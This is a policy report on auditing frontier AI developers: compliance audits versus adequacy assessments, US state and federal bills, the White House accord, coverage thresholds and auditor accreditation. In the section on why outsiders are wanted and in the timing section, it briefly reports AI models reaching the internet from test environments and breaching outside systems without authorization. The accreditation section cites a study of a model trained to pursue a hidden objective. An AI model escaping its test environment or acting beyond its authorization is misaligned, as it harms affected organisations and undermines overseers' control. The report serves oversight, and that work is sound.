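# Accrediting AI auditors and running a compliance audit regime

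## What an AI compliance audit is and who takes part

An AI compliance audit is an independent check of whether an AI developer has complied with a law or its own published rules. It is modeled on financial auditing, in which an outside accountant examines a company's books and signs an opinion on them. This report mostly concerns frontier developers, which train general-purpose AI models using more computing power than a threshold set by law. These developers write frontier AI frameworks, which set out their rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of mass casualties or very large damage from one incident.

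Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test, before releasing any model, whether it gives real help to someone building a biological weapon. The developer releases three models over a year. An outside auditor asks for the dated test logs, the records of each release decision and the identifiers of the exact versions tested, and then interviews the staff who ran the tests.

- For model A, the logs show a test 20 days before release, on the version that went out. The developer kept its promise.
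- For model C, the logs show a test four days after release. The developer broke its promise.
- For model B, staff ran the test in time, then trained the model for two more weeks and released the result without testing again. Whether that counts as a breach depends on how the framework defines a "model". If it has no definition, the auditor has to make a judgement and explain it in the report.

The auditor did not check whether the weapons test was any good, and it could have been just ten easy questions. An adequacy assessment is a judgement of whether a developer's safety measures are good enough, whatever its own framework says, and it takes different evidence and skills than a compliance audit.

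The main federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has both, though Congress has not passed it. Under the bill, large developers would hire a third party every year for a compliance audit. The very largest would also retain an independent verification organization (IVO), the name US laws and bills give to an outside body designated or licensed to assess AI risks. The IVO would judge whether the developer's measures reduce catastrophic risk far enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh it. Policy Gradients, a newsletter that supports the bill, likewise says that the IVO judges whether the developer's framework would work if followed, while the auditor certifies that the developer does follow it. If a regulator relies only on compliance audits, a developer can pass every one while following a weak framework.

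### The four parties

The regulator enforces the law and acts on audit findings. The accrediting authority decides who is competent and impartial enough to audit. The auditor examines a company's systems and practices, and that company is called the auditee.

One body can hold two of these roles. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules for developers and also license the IVOs. A role can also go unfilled. The bill has no accrediting authority for compliance auditors, and each developer would pick its own. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other.

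The bill's audit clause is unusually explicit about what the parties owe one another. The auditee must give the auditor timely access to records, staff and systems, including unredacted versions of whatever it has published, and pay a fee that does not depend on the result. It may protect its secrets by making the auditor read on its premises or by restricting notes. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the auditee must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Under Secretary and the Attorney General.

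The auditor owes the auditee confidentiality. The report has to explain any material deviation and the auditee's reasons for it, so the auditor also owes the auditee a fair account of those reasons. The auditor owes everyone else a report they can check. Under the bill, the report would list the people involved, their conflicts of interest, the methods and the kinds of information reviewed, and the lead auditor would sign it.

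The accrediting authority should publish its criteria before auditors apply. It should also give regulators and auditees a list of accredited firms, and remove those that no longer meet the criteria. The regulator should give developers clear requirements early enough for them to prepare. The bill would allow 180 days after enactment for the minimum rules on frameworks. The regulator should also protect the secrets that auditors and developers disclose in the reports, and make sure officials read them, since an unread audit changes little.

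### How an audit differs from other checks

In a benchmark test, staff measure a model by giving it a fixed set of questions, such as several hundred on virology, and scoring its answers. An auditor uses the score as evidence to check whether staff ran the test when the framework required it, and whether the developer held back the release if the score crossed its own limit.

In red-teaming, people spend days or weeks attacking a model to make it misbehave, then list the failures they find. They do not need a written requirement to compare the failures with. If they find no failures, the model may be safe, or the team may have lacked time or skill.

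Product certification is a closer comparison to a compliance audit. An examiner judges a product against a technical standard before sale, and the seller gets a certificate for that product. In the European Union, organisations designated by member states, called notified bodies, do this for some AI systems. A compliance audit of a frontier developer instead covers the company's conduct over a period, usually a year, so a clean result does not show whether any particular model is safe to sell.

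A regulator's inspection may check the same things as an audit, but inspectors are government officials who act under legal powers. An auditor is usually a private firm hired and paid by the company it audits. It can report a breach but cannot fine anyone for it.

People often use these terms more loosely. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) treats third-party assessment as a set of related practices in which outsiders assess, evaluate, audit or verify AI systems. Common usage allows a company that pays for a week of red-teaming to call it an outside audit, so the scope of a report matters more than its title.

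### Why anyone wants outsiders

Developers hold nearly all the evidence, including test logs, unreleased versions and internal arguments about whether to ship a model. Desai (2026) observes in *Schellman CEO* that developers have also mostly assessed themselves.

The public learned of several AI testing incidents in 2026 because the developers chose to disclose them. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorization after reaching the internet from test environments, and Meta and OpenAI disclosed testing incidents of their own. Someone with access to the developers' logs could check whether they disclosed every incident.

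The Center for Democracy and Technology argues that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and brings in a wider range of expertise than purely internal review. The Center also acknowledges that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want are very hard to build, and that there is little agreement on which risks matter most or how they would arise. These problems mostly affect adequacy assessments. An auditor can establish that a test took place four days late without a settled science of AI testing. This is probably the best argument for starting with compliance audits, but they cannot be the whole regime because they leave adequacy unassessed.

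Advocates often compare AI auditing with accountancy. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the books of the energy company Enron, as an example of what auditors risk when they sign. That risk did not stop Andersen from approving the books, and an AI audit regime that relied on reputation alone would have the same weakness.

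### The rules in December 2026

Only one US state has so far required frontier developers to undergo audits. Most other measures deal with who the auditors should be, or are still proposals.

- Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, is the first US audit mandate. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026. It requires an independent third-party audit every year, along with a published framework, and its parts take effect on separate dates, so the signature did not start every duty at once.
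- California SB 813 and AB 1405 became law together when the governor signed them on 9 September 2026. By the state's default rule, statutes signed then take effect on 1 January 2027, though particular duties can start later. Under SB 813, as the Transparency Coalition describes it, a state agency is to convene working groups on standards and procedures for IVOs. AB 1405 sets up a public registry of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit.
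- Virginia HB 797, enacted in 2026, orders a study. A legislative commission is to investigate the licensing of IVOs and recommend legislation, which the coalition expects lawmakers to take up in early 2027.
- The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is a bill. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. The last action in LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill-tracking entry from September, is its referral to two House committees that same day.
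- The EU AI Act is law and has been in force since 1 August 2024, with duties that begin in phases. Those on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission supervises these models itself, and the Act contains no yearly outside audit of the Illinois kind.

Eleven AI bills in Congress cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senate negotiators have a separate draft that would put a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

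### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page text with four layers of control. According to Mascellino, a developer should have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The accord is not legally binding, but Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

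The signatories had no deadlines until they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. They agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. They will also aim to have a board committee review compliance by the end of January. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The order of the dates is also odd, because a company can meet both deadlines and still hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards for the auditor to check against.

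Desai has made the most direct criticism, that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from a rule requiring accreditation, but the gap is real. The accord provides for only two of the four parties, the auditee and the auditor. It has no accrediting authority and no regulator with power to act on a bad report.

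### Federal law over state law

If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) as introduced, Section 9 would override, or pre-empt, the state audit mandate. It would stop states from adopting or enforcing any law that puts "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and verification, or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names Illinois SB 315, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as the targets. States could still regulate how people use AI systems, protect minors and set terms for their own purchases. Their attorneys general could also opt in to receive certain reports and sue developers under the federal law.

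California's new registry might survive the bill's bar, because the bar protects developers, which the bill defines as entities that build, train or own AI models, and AB 1405 puts its duty on auditors. A court could still find that the registry conflicts with the federal scheme, for instance if California refused to register an IVO that the Under Secretary had licensed.

The sponsors want uniform national standards instead of a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. The argument has some force for audits, because a developer under several state mandates could end up paying for several reports on the same framework. But under the bill, no state could demand a stricter audit than the federal one. An earlier draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have limited the override of state law to three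 years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June, but Section 9 of the July bill has no end date.

The bill could also leave a gap of up to a year in which no American law would oblige a frontier developer to have an audit. If it became law on 1 March 2027, Illinois would lose the power to enforce its audit mandate that day, because Section 9 has no delayed start. Developers already large enough to be covered would have until 1 March 2028 to retain a federal compliance auditor. Congress could close the gap by adding one sentence that kept state mandates in force until the first federal audits were due.

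Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to persist after the November 2026 elections but thinks the new Congress could bring a federal standard. The Illinois mandate remains in place until Congress does so.

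## Deciding whom to audit, when, and against what standard

### Whom to cover

Illinois requires audits only of developers that meet two thresholds. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a developer must have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Together with its affiliates, it must also have had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. California's and New York's frontier AI laws have materially identical thresholds, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

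The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, has the same computing threshold. It then sorts developers into tiers by revenue and AI spending, each totaled over the previous 36 months. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, and would need a yearly compliance audit. A "very large" one has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, and would also need adequacy assessments. These figures come from the July text, which Representative Trahan has since revised. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the bill would not pre-empt stronger state laws.

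If Congress had passed the July text and its audit duties had begun, three hypothetical developers would be in the following positions on 1 January 2028, when the Illinois audit duty starts.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for largest model | 4 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| Revenue in 2027 | $12 billion | $60 million | $900 million |
| Revenue, 2025–2027 | $25 billion | $80 million | $1.5 billion |
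| AI spending, 2025–2027 | $30 billion | $4 billion | $2 billion |
| Under SB 315 | Compliance audit | No audit | No audit |
| Under the FRONTIER Act (July text) | Compliance audit and adequacy assessments | Compliance audit | No audit |

Birch is a young laboratory with rich investors and few customers. Illinois would not require it to be audited because its sales are small, but the bill would because its spending is large. Spending is the better guide to what a laboratory is building. But the bill requires sales as well as spending, so a laboratory that spent $12 billion and sold almost nothing would not need an audit under either, even if its own staff used a dangerous model every day. A retail group with $40 billion in yearly sales that trained one model above the computing threshold, and spent only $600 million on AI, would need an audit in Illinois but not under the bill.

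Cedar has built a model as capable as Birch's with less than a third of the computing, and neither measure covers it. This gap will grow as training becomes more efficient. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026 would take 5 × 10²⁵ in 2028, half the threshold. The bill requires the Under Secretary to review the thresholds every two years and consider such gains, but it allows only increases. To keep covering models with the same abilities, a regulator needs the power to lower the computing threshold.

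The case for high thresholds is that most developers pose no catastrophic risk and should not pay for audits. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor of the bill, told Ripon Advance that it focuses on only a handful of companies. That aim is reasonable, but it makes the exact wording of the definitions very important, and two of them are weak.

- **Affiliates.** SB 315 counts the revenue of any company that controls the developer, directly or indirectly. The July bill mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, it would ignore the revenue of a parent that owned Birch outright with no holding company in between.
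- **Modified models.** Suppose a company downloads someone else's frontier model and fine-tunes it for a month. Both measures count the original training run, so the result is a frontier model. Whether the company has "trained" one, and so become a frontier developer, is unclear. The regulator should settle this before the first audits.

### When to audit

Both SB 315 and the bill make yearly audits the default. A newly covered developer in Illinois has 90 days after it first qualifies to hire an auditor, or until 1 January 2028 if that is later. A fixed cycle lets everyone plan and can catch breaches that nobody has complained about, but it is slow. Model B in the earlier example had two more weeks of training after its test and no second test. If it was released on 10 March 2028 and an auditor examined that year's records in January and February 2029, the public might not read about the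 missing test until March or April, about a year after the release. SB 315 does not guarantee even that timing, because it sets deadlines for hiring the auditor and for publishing the report once it arrives, but none for finishing the audit.

Audits triggered by an incident or a major change happen sooner than scheduled ones. Under the July bill, an IVO would report on each very large developer at least every six months. The Under Secretary could demand an extra assessment at any time, for example after a critical safety incident or a substantial modification to a model. The IVO would also have to send a supplemental report within seven days of concluding that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. These requirements don't apply to compliance audits, so Birch would still have only its yearly audit.

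How often this trigger applies depends on how the law defines an incident. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI companies disclosed new cases that month of AI agents breaching outside systems, including government websites, during testing. Under the bill, any loss of control of a frontier model is a critical safety incident, so a breach of this kind could justify an extra assessment. SB 315, by contrast, counts loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and applies the same condition to the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Most near misses would fall outside that definition, and SB 315 does not require an audit even after an incident that meets it.

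The bill's other trigger, a "substantial modification", is circular. It means a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as a new feature or the release of its weights, that makes a new risk assessment necessary. Someone has to decide that an assessment is needed before the trigger applies. Model B's two extra weeks of training might not count, since they changed the model rather than its deployment. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write criteria, which should include measurable thresholds, such as further training that uses more than 5% of the original training compute.

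A regulator can also require a check before release. Another bill, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would make developers get government approval before releasing an advanced model, according to Hashim and colleagues. Under that rule, an examiner would have caught model B's missing test before release. But every release would have to wait for the examiner, even those with nothing wrong.

#### Audits on suspicion

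Canada's government proposed to order audits only when it had grounds to suspect a breach. Its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of Bill C-27, never became law. It lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, according to KYE Protocol's *AIDA — Artificial Intelligence and Data Act*, a compliance-tracking page. Charland, Savoie and van den Berg (2022), in *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27*, describe the powers that a minister would have had:

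1. Order a company to hand over its records on an AI system.
2. Given reasonable grounds to believe that the company had broken the rules, order an audit at its expense.
3. Order the company to take specific measures to address what the audit report covered.
4. Order the company to stop using a high-impact system, or offering it to others, if there were reasonable grounds to believe that its use created a serious risk of imminent harm.

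The minister could have skipped to the last step without waiting for an audit, and could have filed any of these orders in the Federal Court to make it enforceable as a court order.

This approach places very little burden on careful companies. But the minister needs grounds for suspicion, and the evidence is in the company's own logs. Model B's missing test would probably have come to light only if an employee reported it. According to a transcript on openparliament.ca, a member of the parliamentary committee studying the bill pointed out that it did not require AI systems to be assessed before they went on sale. By then, the government had proposed amendments that would have required developers to assess possible harms and test their safeguards before release.

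The audit power had two further weaknesses. The minister could have let the suspected company audit itself, and the bill left the auditor's qualifications to later regulations. While the bill was pending, *Auditors have a role in Canadian AI governance initiatives*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, pointed out that nobody could yet know who would qualify.

#### A mixed schedule

China combines a fixed cycle with ordered audits. Its Measures for the Administration of Personal Information Protection Compliance Audits have been in force since 1 May 2025. They deal with data protection and not with AI safety, but an AI regulator could borrow the design. A company that handles the personal information of more than 10 million people must have an audit at least once every two years. Regulators can also order any company that handles personal information to hire an outside auditor in three situations:

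- They find serious risks in how it handles the information.
- Its practices may infringe the rights of many people.
- It has a security incident that affects the information of at least a million people, or the sensitive information of at least 100,000.

The numbers leave little room to argue about whether an incident was big enough.

For frontier AI, yearly compliance audits combined with a power to order extra ones seem better than any single trigger. The yearly audit would reveal that model B's test was missing even if nobody reported it. The power to order extra audits would let the regulator act in April on a tip it received in March, instead of waiting for the next yearly audit.

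### Against what standard

Under the July bill, a compliance auditor would check the developer only against its own framework. Under SB 315, the auditor checks compliance with all of Section 10 of the Act, which requires the developer to follow its framework, cover ten listed topics in it, publish a report on each new model and send the state summaries of the risks from its internal use of models. An Illinois auditor could therefore fault a framework that omitted cybersecurity. But Section 10 only requires the framework to describe the developer's approach to each topic, so a poor approach would pass if the developer described and followed it.

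Suppose Alder promises in its framework to hold back any model that enables more than 80% of novices to complete a set of weapons-related laboratory tasks. Its new model enables 65% to do so, up from 10% without AI. Alder releases the model and passes its compliance audit. Birch sets its limit at 20%. Its model enables 22% to complete the tasks, and Birch releases it anyway. The auditor reports a material deviation by Birch, even though Birch's model is safer than Alder's.

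Developers could respond to this by promising less. Both SB 315 and the bill let a developer loosen its framework if it publishes a justification within 30 days.

An adequacy assessor would ask why Alder chose 80% and need a measure of "good enough" to judge the answer. The July bill provides one by requiring that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

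#### Trying out the bill's test

The simplest way to apply the test is to compare expected values. Let *B* be the model's yearly benefits, *p* the yearly probability of a catastrophe and *L* the loss it would cause, in dollars. The safety measures are acceptable if *B* > *p* × *L*. Suppose the model brings $20 billion in benefits a year and the assessor values each life at $10 million.

- **An accident that kills 1,000 people and destroys $5 billion of property.** The loss is $15 billion. The model passes even if such an accident is certain to happen every year.
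- **A pandemic that kills 10 million people.** The loss is $100 trillion, counting only the deaths. The model passes if the probability is below 1 in 5,000 a year.

Few regulators would accept the first result, which comes from letting commercial benefits offset deaths. Under that approach, a more lucrative model would be allowed to be more dangerous, and the people who benefit may not be the ones who bear the risk.

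In the pandemic case, the assessor cannot measure *p* well enough, because there is no record of pandemics caused by AI to check an estimate against. One assessor might put *p* at 1 in 2,000, for an expected loss of $50 billion, and fail the model. Another might put it at 1 in 10,000, for an expected loss of $10 billion, and pass it.

The benefits are also uncertain, partly because the bill does not specify what to compare them with. If customers could use last year's model instead, the new one might add only $2 billion in benefits, and the highest acceptable probability would fall from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50,000. An IVO's safety experts may also know little about forecasting benefits, and would probably have to rely on the developer's own figures.

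Under the bill, an assessor should consider probability and size but need not multiply them. A defender of the test could therefore reply that the assessor can give extra weight to the worst outcomes. That would avoid the first result but leave even more to the assessor's discretion.

The test also does not account for cheap improvements. Suppose the probability of the pandemic is 1 in 10,000, so the model passes, and a $30 million filter would halve that probability. The filter would reduce the expected loss by $5 billion a year, but the bill's definition does not require the filter. Under British workplace safety law, by contrast, an employer must keep reducing a risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the gain. An auditor could apply that standard more easily, because it involves comparing two definite options. The filter would be worth buying even if the assessor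 had overestimated its value a hundredfold.

So an auditor could not apply the bill's test by calculation and would need a standard from elsewhere. Each organization applying for an IVO licence would propose its own metrics and methods. The Under Secretary would have to find them adequate and would also set minimum requirements for assessments. Unless those requirements were specific, two IVOs could measure "acceptable" differently, and developers could hire the more lenient one. The Under Secretary could prevent this by publishing the highest tolerable probability for each scale of harm. A simpler option is to list the safeguards a developer needs once its model reaches a given ability, since an assessor can check whether they exist and work, without having to estimate the probability of a pandemic.

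### Public bodies or private firms

Adequacy assessments can require access to a model's internal workings and to test results that would help someone build a weapon. Compliance audits mostly require access to records and staff, so the two jobs may suit different auditors.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes in other fields, including aircraft safety, cybersecurity at nuclear plants and company accounts. It found that public bodies tend to do more of the auditing when failures could badly hurt outsiders, the risks are uncertain, checking a company's claims is expensive, and the evidence is sensitive. Public bodies are also more involved in industries with few companies. Federal officials judge the cybersecurity of US nuclear plants themselves, but leave most of the auditing of company accounts and radio devices to private parties.

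The main argument for public auditors is that they are independent, because they do not need the auditee to rehire them. They can also hold security clearances and have legal powers to demand access, and they learn about the technology by examining it. But governments adjust staff and budgets slowly, and a public body without enough experts would produce poor audits or long delays.

Private firms can add staff as the number of audits grows, and they can specialize. Competition may also lead them to develop better methods. But a firm chosen by the auditee has a reason to be lenient, and rules such as auditor rotation can reduce that incentive but not remove it. Stein and colleagues also consider a middle option, in which the government appoints a private auditor. The auditee then has no say in the choice, but the firm can still have a conflict of interest if it sells consulting to the same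 company.

They propose to divide the work by how sensitive it is:

- **Public bodies, or experts they appoint,** would directly run tests for critical risks, such as those to national security, that need access to a model's internals or to other sensitive information.
- **Private firms under public oversight** would audit governance and most security measures. They could also run standard benchmarks, for which they need only send questions to the model and score its answers.

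The evidence for this division is suggestive at best. The study describes who audits in each industry but does not measure whether the audits worked. It assumes that a regime is effective when the type of auditor suits the risks. Some of its measures are also crude, such as counting news search results to gauge public concern. On its three-point scale of conditions that affect who should audit, power-grid cybersecurity scores 1.86 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66. Advanced AI ranges from 1.7 to 2.86, so it could fall below the power grid or above nuclear plants. Anyone who thinks the risks of AI are modest could use the same method to argue for private auditors throughout.

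Still, the proposal makes sense for the most dangerous tests. Few companies train frontier models, so the number of tests may be manageable, and fewer outsiders would handle the most sensitive results.

Both the UK and the US have government institutes that could run these tests, if they have the staff. The UK set up its institute, now called the AI Security Institute, in 2023. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In June 2026, a House committee advanced a bill to establish the center in law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An executive order that month introduced what Latham & Watkins describe as a voluntary government review of new frontier models. By December, Hashim and colleagues described the administration's approach as, in effect, approval before release.

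The July bill instead assigns adequacy assessments, including any sensitive tests, to licensed IVOs. The Under Secretary could order another assessment to reproduce a finding, but an IVO would do that too. Congress could keep the IVOs and still have a government institute run the weapons tests. For model B, the institute would test the final version and pass the result to the IVO, which would judge whether the developer's safeguards were strong enough. A private compliance auditor would check the logs and find that the developer had released the model without repeating its own test.

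## Accrediting the auditors

An accrediting authority needs different tests for compliance auditors and for IVOs, because their work takes different skills. It also has to choose how much to test before an auditor starts work, and how much to leave until someone complains.

### The procedure

A full accreditation procedure has six steps.

1. The authority publishes its criteria and the evidence it will accept for each. "Sufficient technical expertise" is hard to prove or refute. "Two people who have each run biological-risk tests on a frontier model in the past three years" is not.
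2. It receives applications and checks within a few weeks that they are complete. Each should contain staff records, methods, sample reports and the applicant's sources of income.
3. It tests whether the applicant can do the work.
4. It decides by a fixed date and gives written reasons. It can approve an applicant for part of the work, such as cybersecurity but not biology. Anyone it turns down can appeal.
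5. It lists each approved auditor publicly, with the scope of the approval, any conditions and an expiry date.
6. It renews the approval after a fixed term if the auditor passes another test. The international standard for accreditation bodies, ISO/IEC 17011, allows up to five years between full assessments, with checks in between. Two years would suit AI better, because the models and the methods for testing them change so quickly.

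The third step is the hardest. Staff records and manuals show only what an applicant intends to do, so accreditation bodies in other fields also send assessors to watch a real audit. Few AI audits are available to watch, so an authority could set an exam instead. It could write records for an imaginary developer and plant breaches in them, some obvious, like model C's late weapons test in the earlier example, and others debatable, like model B's missing retest.

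The exam has to be long to separate good auditors from poor ones. Suppose a good auditor has a 90% chance of finding each breach, a poor one has a 60% chance, and the pass mark is 80%. With 10 breaches, 93% of good auditors would pass, and so would 17% of poor ones. With 30 breaches, 97% of good auditors would pass and fewer than 2% of poor ones. The records should also contain some harmless oddities, so that an applicant cannot pass by reporting everything.

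An authority can test adequacy assessors by hiding something in a model and asking them to find it, even though nobody can write an answer key for "good enough". In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded. The fourth may have failed for lack of access rather than skill, because it could only send the model questions and couldn't see its weights or training data. A fair exam would give every applicant the same access.

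### Five designs

Current laws and proposals differ mainly in how much of this procedure they require.

| Design | Status in December 2026 | What the auditor must show first | Is approval compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register (California AB 1405) | Law; registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 | Nothing beyond a complete filing | Registration is, for audits of compliance with state law |
| Designation (California SB 813) | Law; criteria due by 1 January 2028 | That it meets published criteria | No |
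| Licence (FRONTIER Act) | Bill | Independence from the AI industry and an adequate plan | Yes for adequacy assessments, no for compliance audits |
| National accreditation and notified bodies (EU AI Act) | Law; designation rules have applied since August 2025 | That its organisation, staff and procedures meet set requirements | Yes, where the Act calls for a notified body |
| No licence (Anthropic's draft) | Draft circulated in Congress | Nothing beyond its own certification | Registration only |

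#### California's register

California will bar unregistered auditors from conducting "covered AI audits" starting in 2029, according to the signed text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. To register, an auditor files its contact details, the laws it audits under, any certifications, a description of up to 500 words and a standard operating procedure. The state's Government Operations Agency then issues a registration number and publishes the filing, with a notice that California does not endorse the auditor.

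The Act does not require the agency to check an applicant's competence before registering it. After registration, the people on an audit must together have the knowledge and skills for it, and the agency may investigate if someone reports a breach. A firm with no AI expertise could therefore register in January 2029, print its registration number on its advertisements and keep auditing until somebody complained, and its clients would have little reason to complain about an undemanding audit.

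Legislators also weakened the filing. An earlier version required a description of the auditor's methods detailed enough for an outsider to assess whether its audits met recognized industry standards. The final text only requires an auditor to refer to the standards it applies and describe the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. The agency can make up for some of this by adopting further professional standards on competence.

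The register may cover auditors hired under other states' laws. Someone auditing Alder under Illinois law would examine controls that Alder also needs under SB 53, California's frontier AI law, so the work could count as a covered audit. The agency should decide before 2029 whether it does.

#### California's designation

SB 813 adds an optional test of competence. By 1 January 2028, the same agency must publish application requirements and criteria for designating IVOs, according to the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Applicants will submit their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must at least consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. The agency's working groups must include AI safety experts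 and engineers from competing AI companies, so companies that will be audited will help write the criteria for their auditors.

The law has no deadline for designating the first IVO, and no developer has to hire one. A developer might hire one for its reputation or for some help in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard identified through SB 813 is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. An early version of the bill would have given civil immunity for harms caused by AI that a designated private body had certified, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). Few developers would have ignored that offer, but a lenient certifier could have left injured people unable to sue.

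#### The federal licence

The FRONTIER Act would make approval compulsory for anyone doing adequacy assessments. Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, an applicant for an IVO licence would submit a plan that covers:

- its benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods
- how it will prescribe corrective action and check that the developer has taken it
- how its methods will keep pace with changes in frontier AI
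- any subcontractors it will use
- the technical qualifications of its staff and subcontractors

To grant a licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant has demonstrated its independence from the AI industry and that "every element" of the plan is adequate to ensure that the models the IVO assesses achieve acceptable risk mitigation. Panels of experts on particular catastrophic risks would advise on these decisions.

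No applicant could meet the second requirement if it were read literally. An IVO can find that a model's safeguards are too weak and recommend better ones, but it cannot make the developer's model safe. The Under Secretary would probably ask instead whether the plan would reliably detect weak safeguards, and Congress should write that test into the bill.

The panels are a good idea because a virologist can question an applicant's virology far better than a licensing official can. But they could be hard to fill, since many of the people who know frontier models best work for developers or for organisations that may want licences themselves.

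A compliance auditor would not need a licence, so the developer that hired it would be the first to judge its competence. The bill's test of competence includes experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety. Under that wording, an accounting firm that once hired a safety consultant might qualify, while a new firm founded by three leading safety researchers might not, because it had never employed anyone.

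#### No licence

In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check developers' models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. California's register also admits anyone who files the paperwork, but its agency can raise the standard later.

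Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicts that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Suppose one quotes $2 million for 12 weeks of testing and interviews, and another quotes $300,000 for two weeks of reading documents. If both have certified themselves, either audit would satisfy the law, and a careful developer would pay $1.7 million more than a careless rival.

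Anthropic had asked for more in June, when its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called on governments and industry to set standards for "qualified independent evaluators" and its accompanying framework suggested exploring a licensing system. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the draft left out some of what Anthropic would ultimately like to see in law (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The company has promised to rewrite the wording on pre-emption of state laws, but that alone would not create standards for evaluators.

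### International standards and EU notified bodies

In many other industries, regulators rely on a chain of accreditation instead of examining every auditor themselves. A national accreditation body checks certification firms, and those firms check companies or products. The standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

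- ISO/IEC 17021-1 is for firms that certify management systems, meaning the policies, roles and routines a company uses to run some part of its work.
- ISO/IEC 17065 is for firms that certify products, processes and services.
- ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements to 17021-1 for firms that certify AI management systems. Among other things, it covers what their auditors need to know about AI.

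An accreditation body uses ISO/IEC 42006 to check a certification firm, and the firm uses ISO/IEC 42001 to check the developer's management system. Only the developer, working within that system, tests the model. Accreditation under 42006 is therefore not evidence about a model, though a buyer could easily mistake it for that.

Alder's lax limit of 80%, for example, let it release a model that enabled 65% of novices to complete weapons-related tasks. A certification firm would examine whether Alder had a process for assessing risks, whether managers had approved the limit, and whether staff followed the process and corrected their mistakes. Alder could do well on all of these, and the firm could properly certify it, because ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be.

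These standards are more useful for compliance audits. A firm accredited under 42006 should know how to sample records, interview staff and document its findings, the skills an auditor needs to catch model C's late test. A regulator could accept the accreditation as proof of those skills and examine the firm only on frontier AI.

Product certification under ISO/IEC 17065 looks closer to an adequacy assessment, because the certifier examines the product itself. But certification needs a standard that the product can pass or fail. There is no agreed standard for catastrophic risk in frontier models, so accrediting firms to certify them achieves little until one exists.

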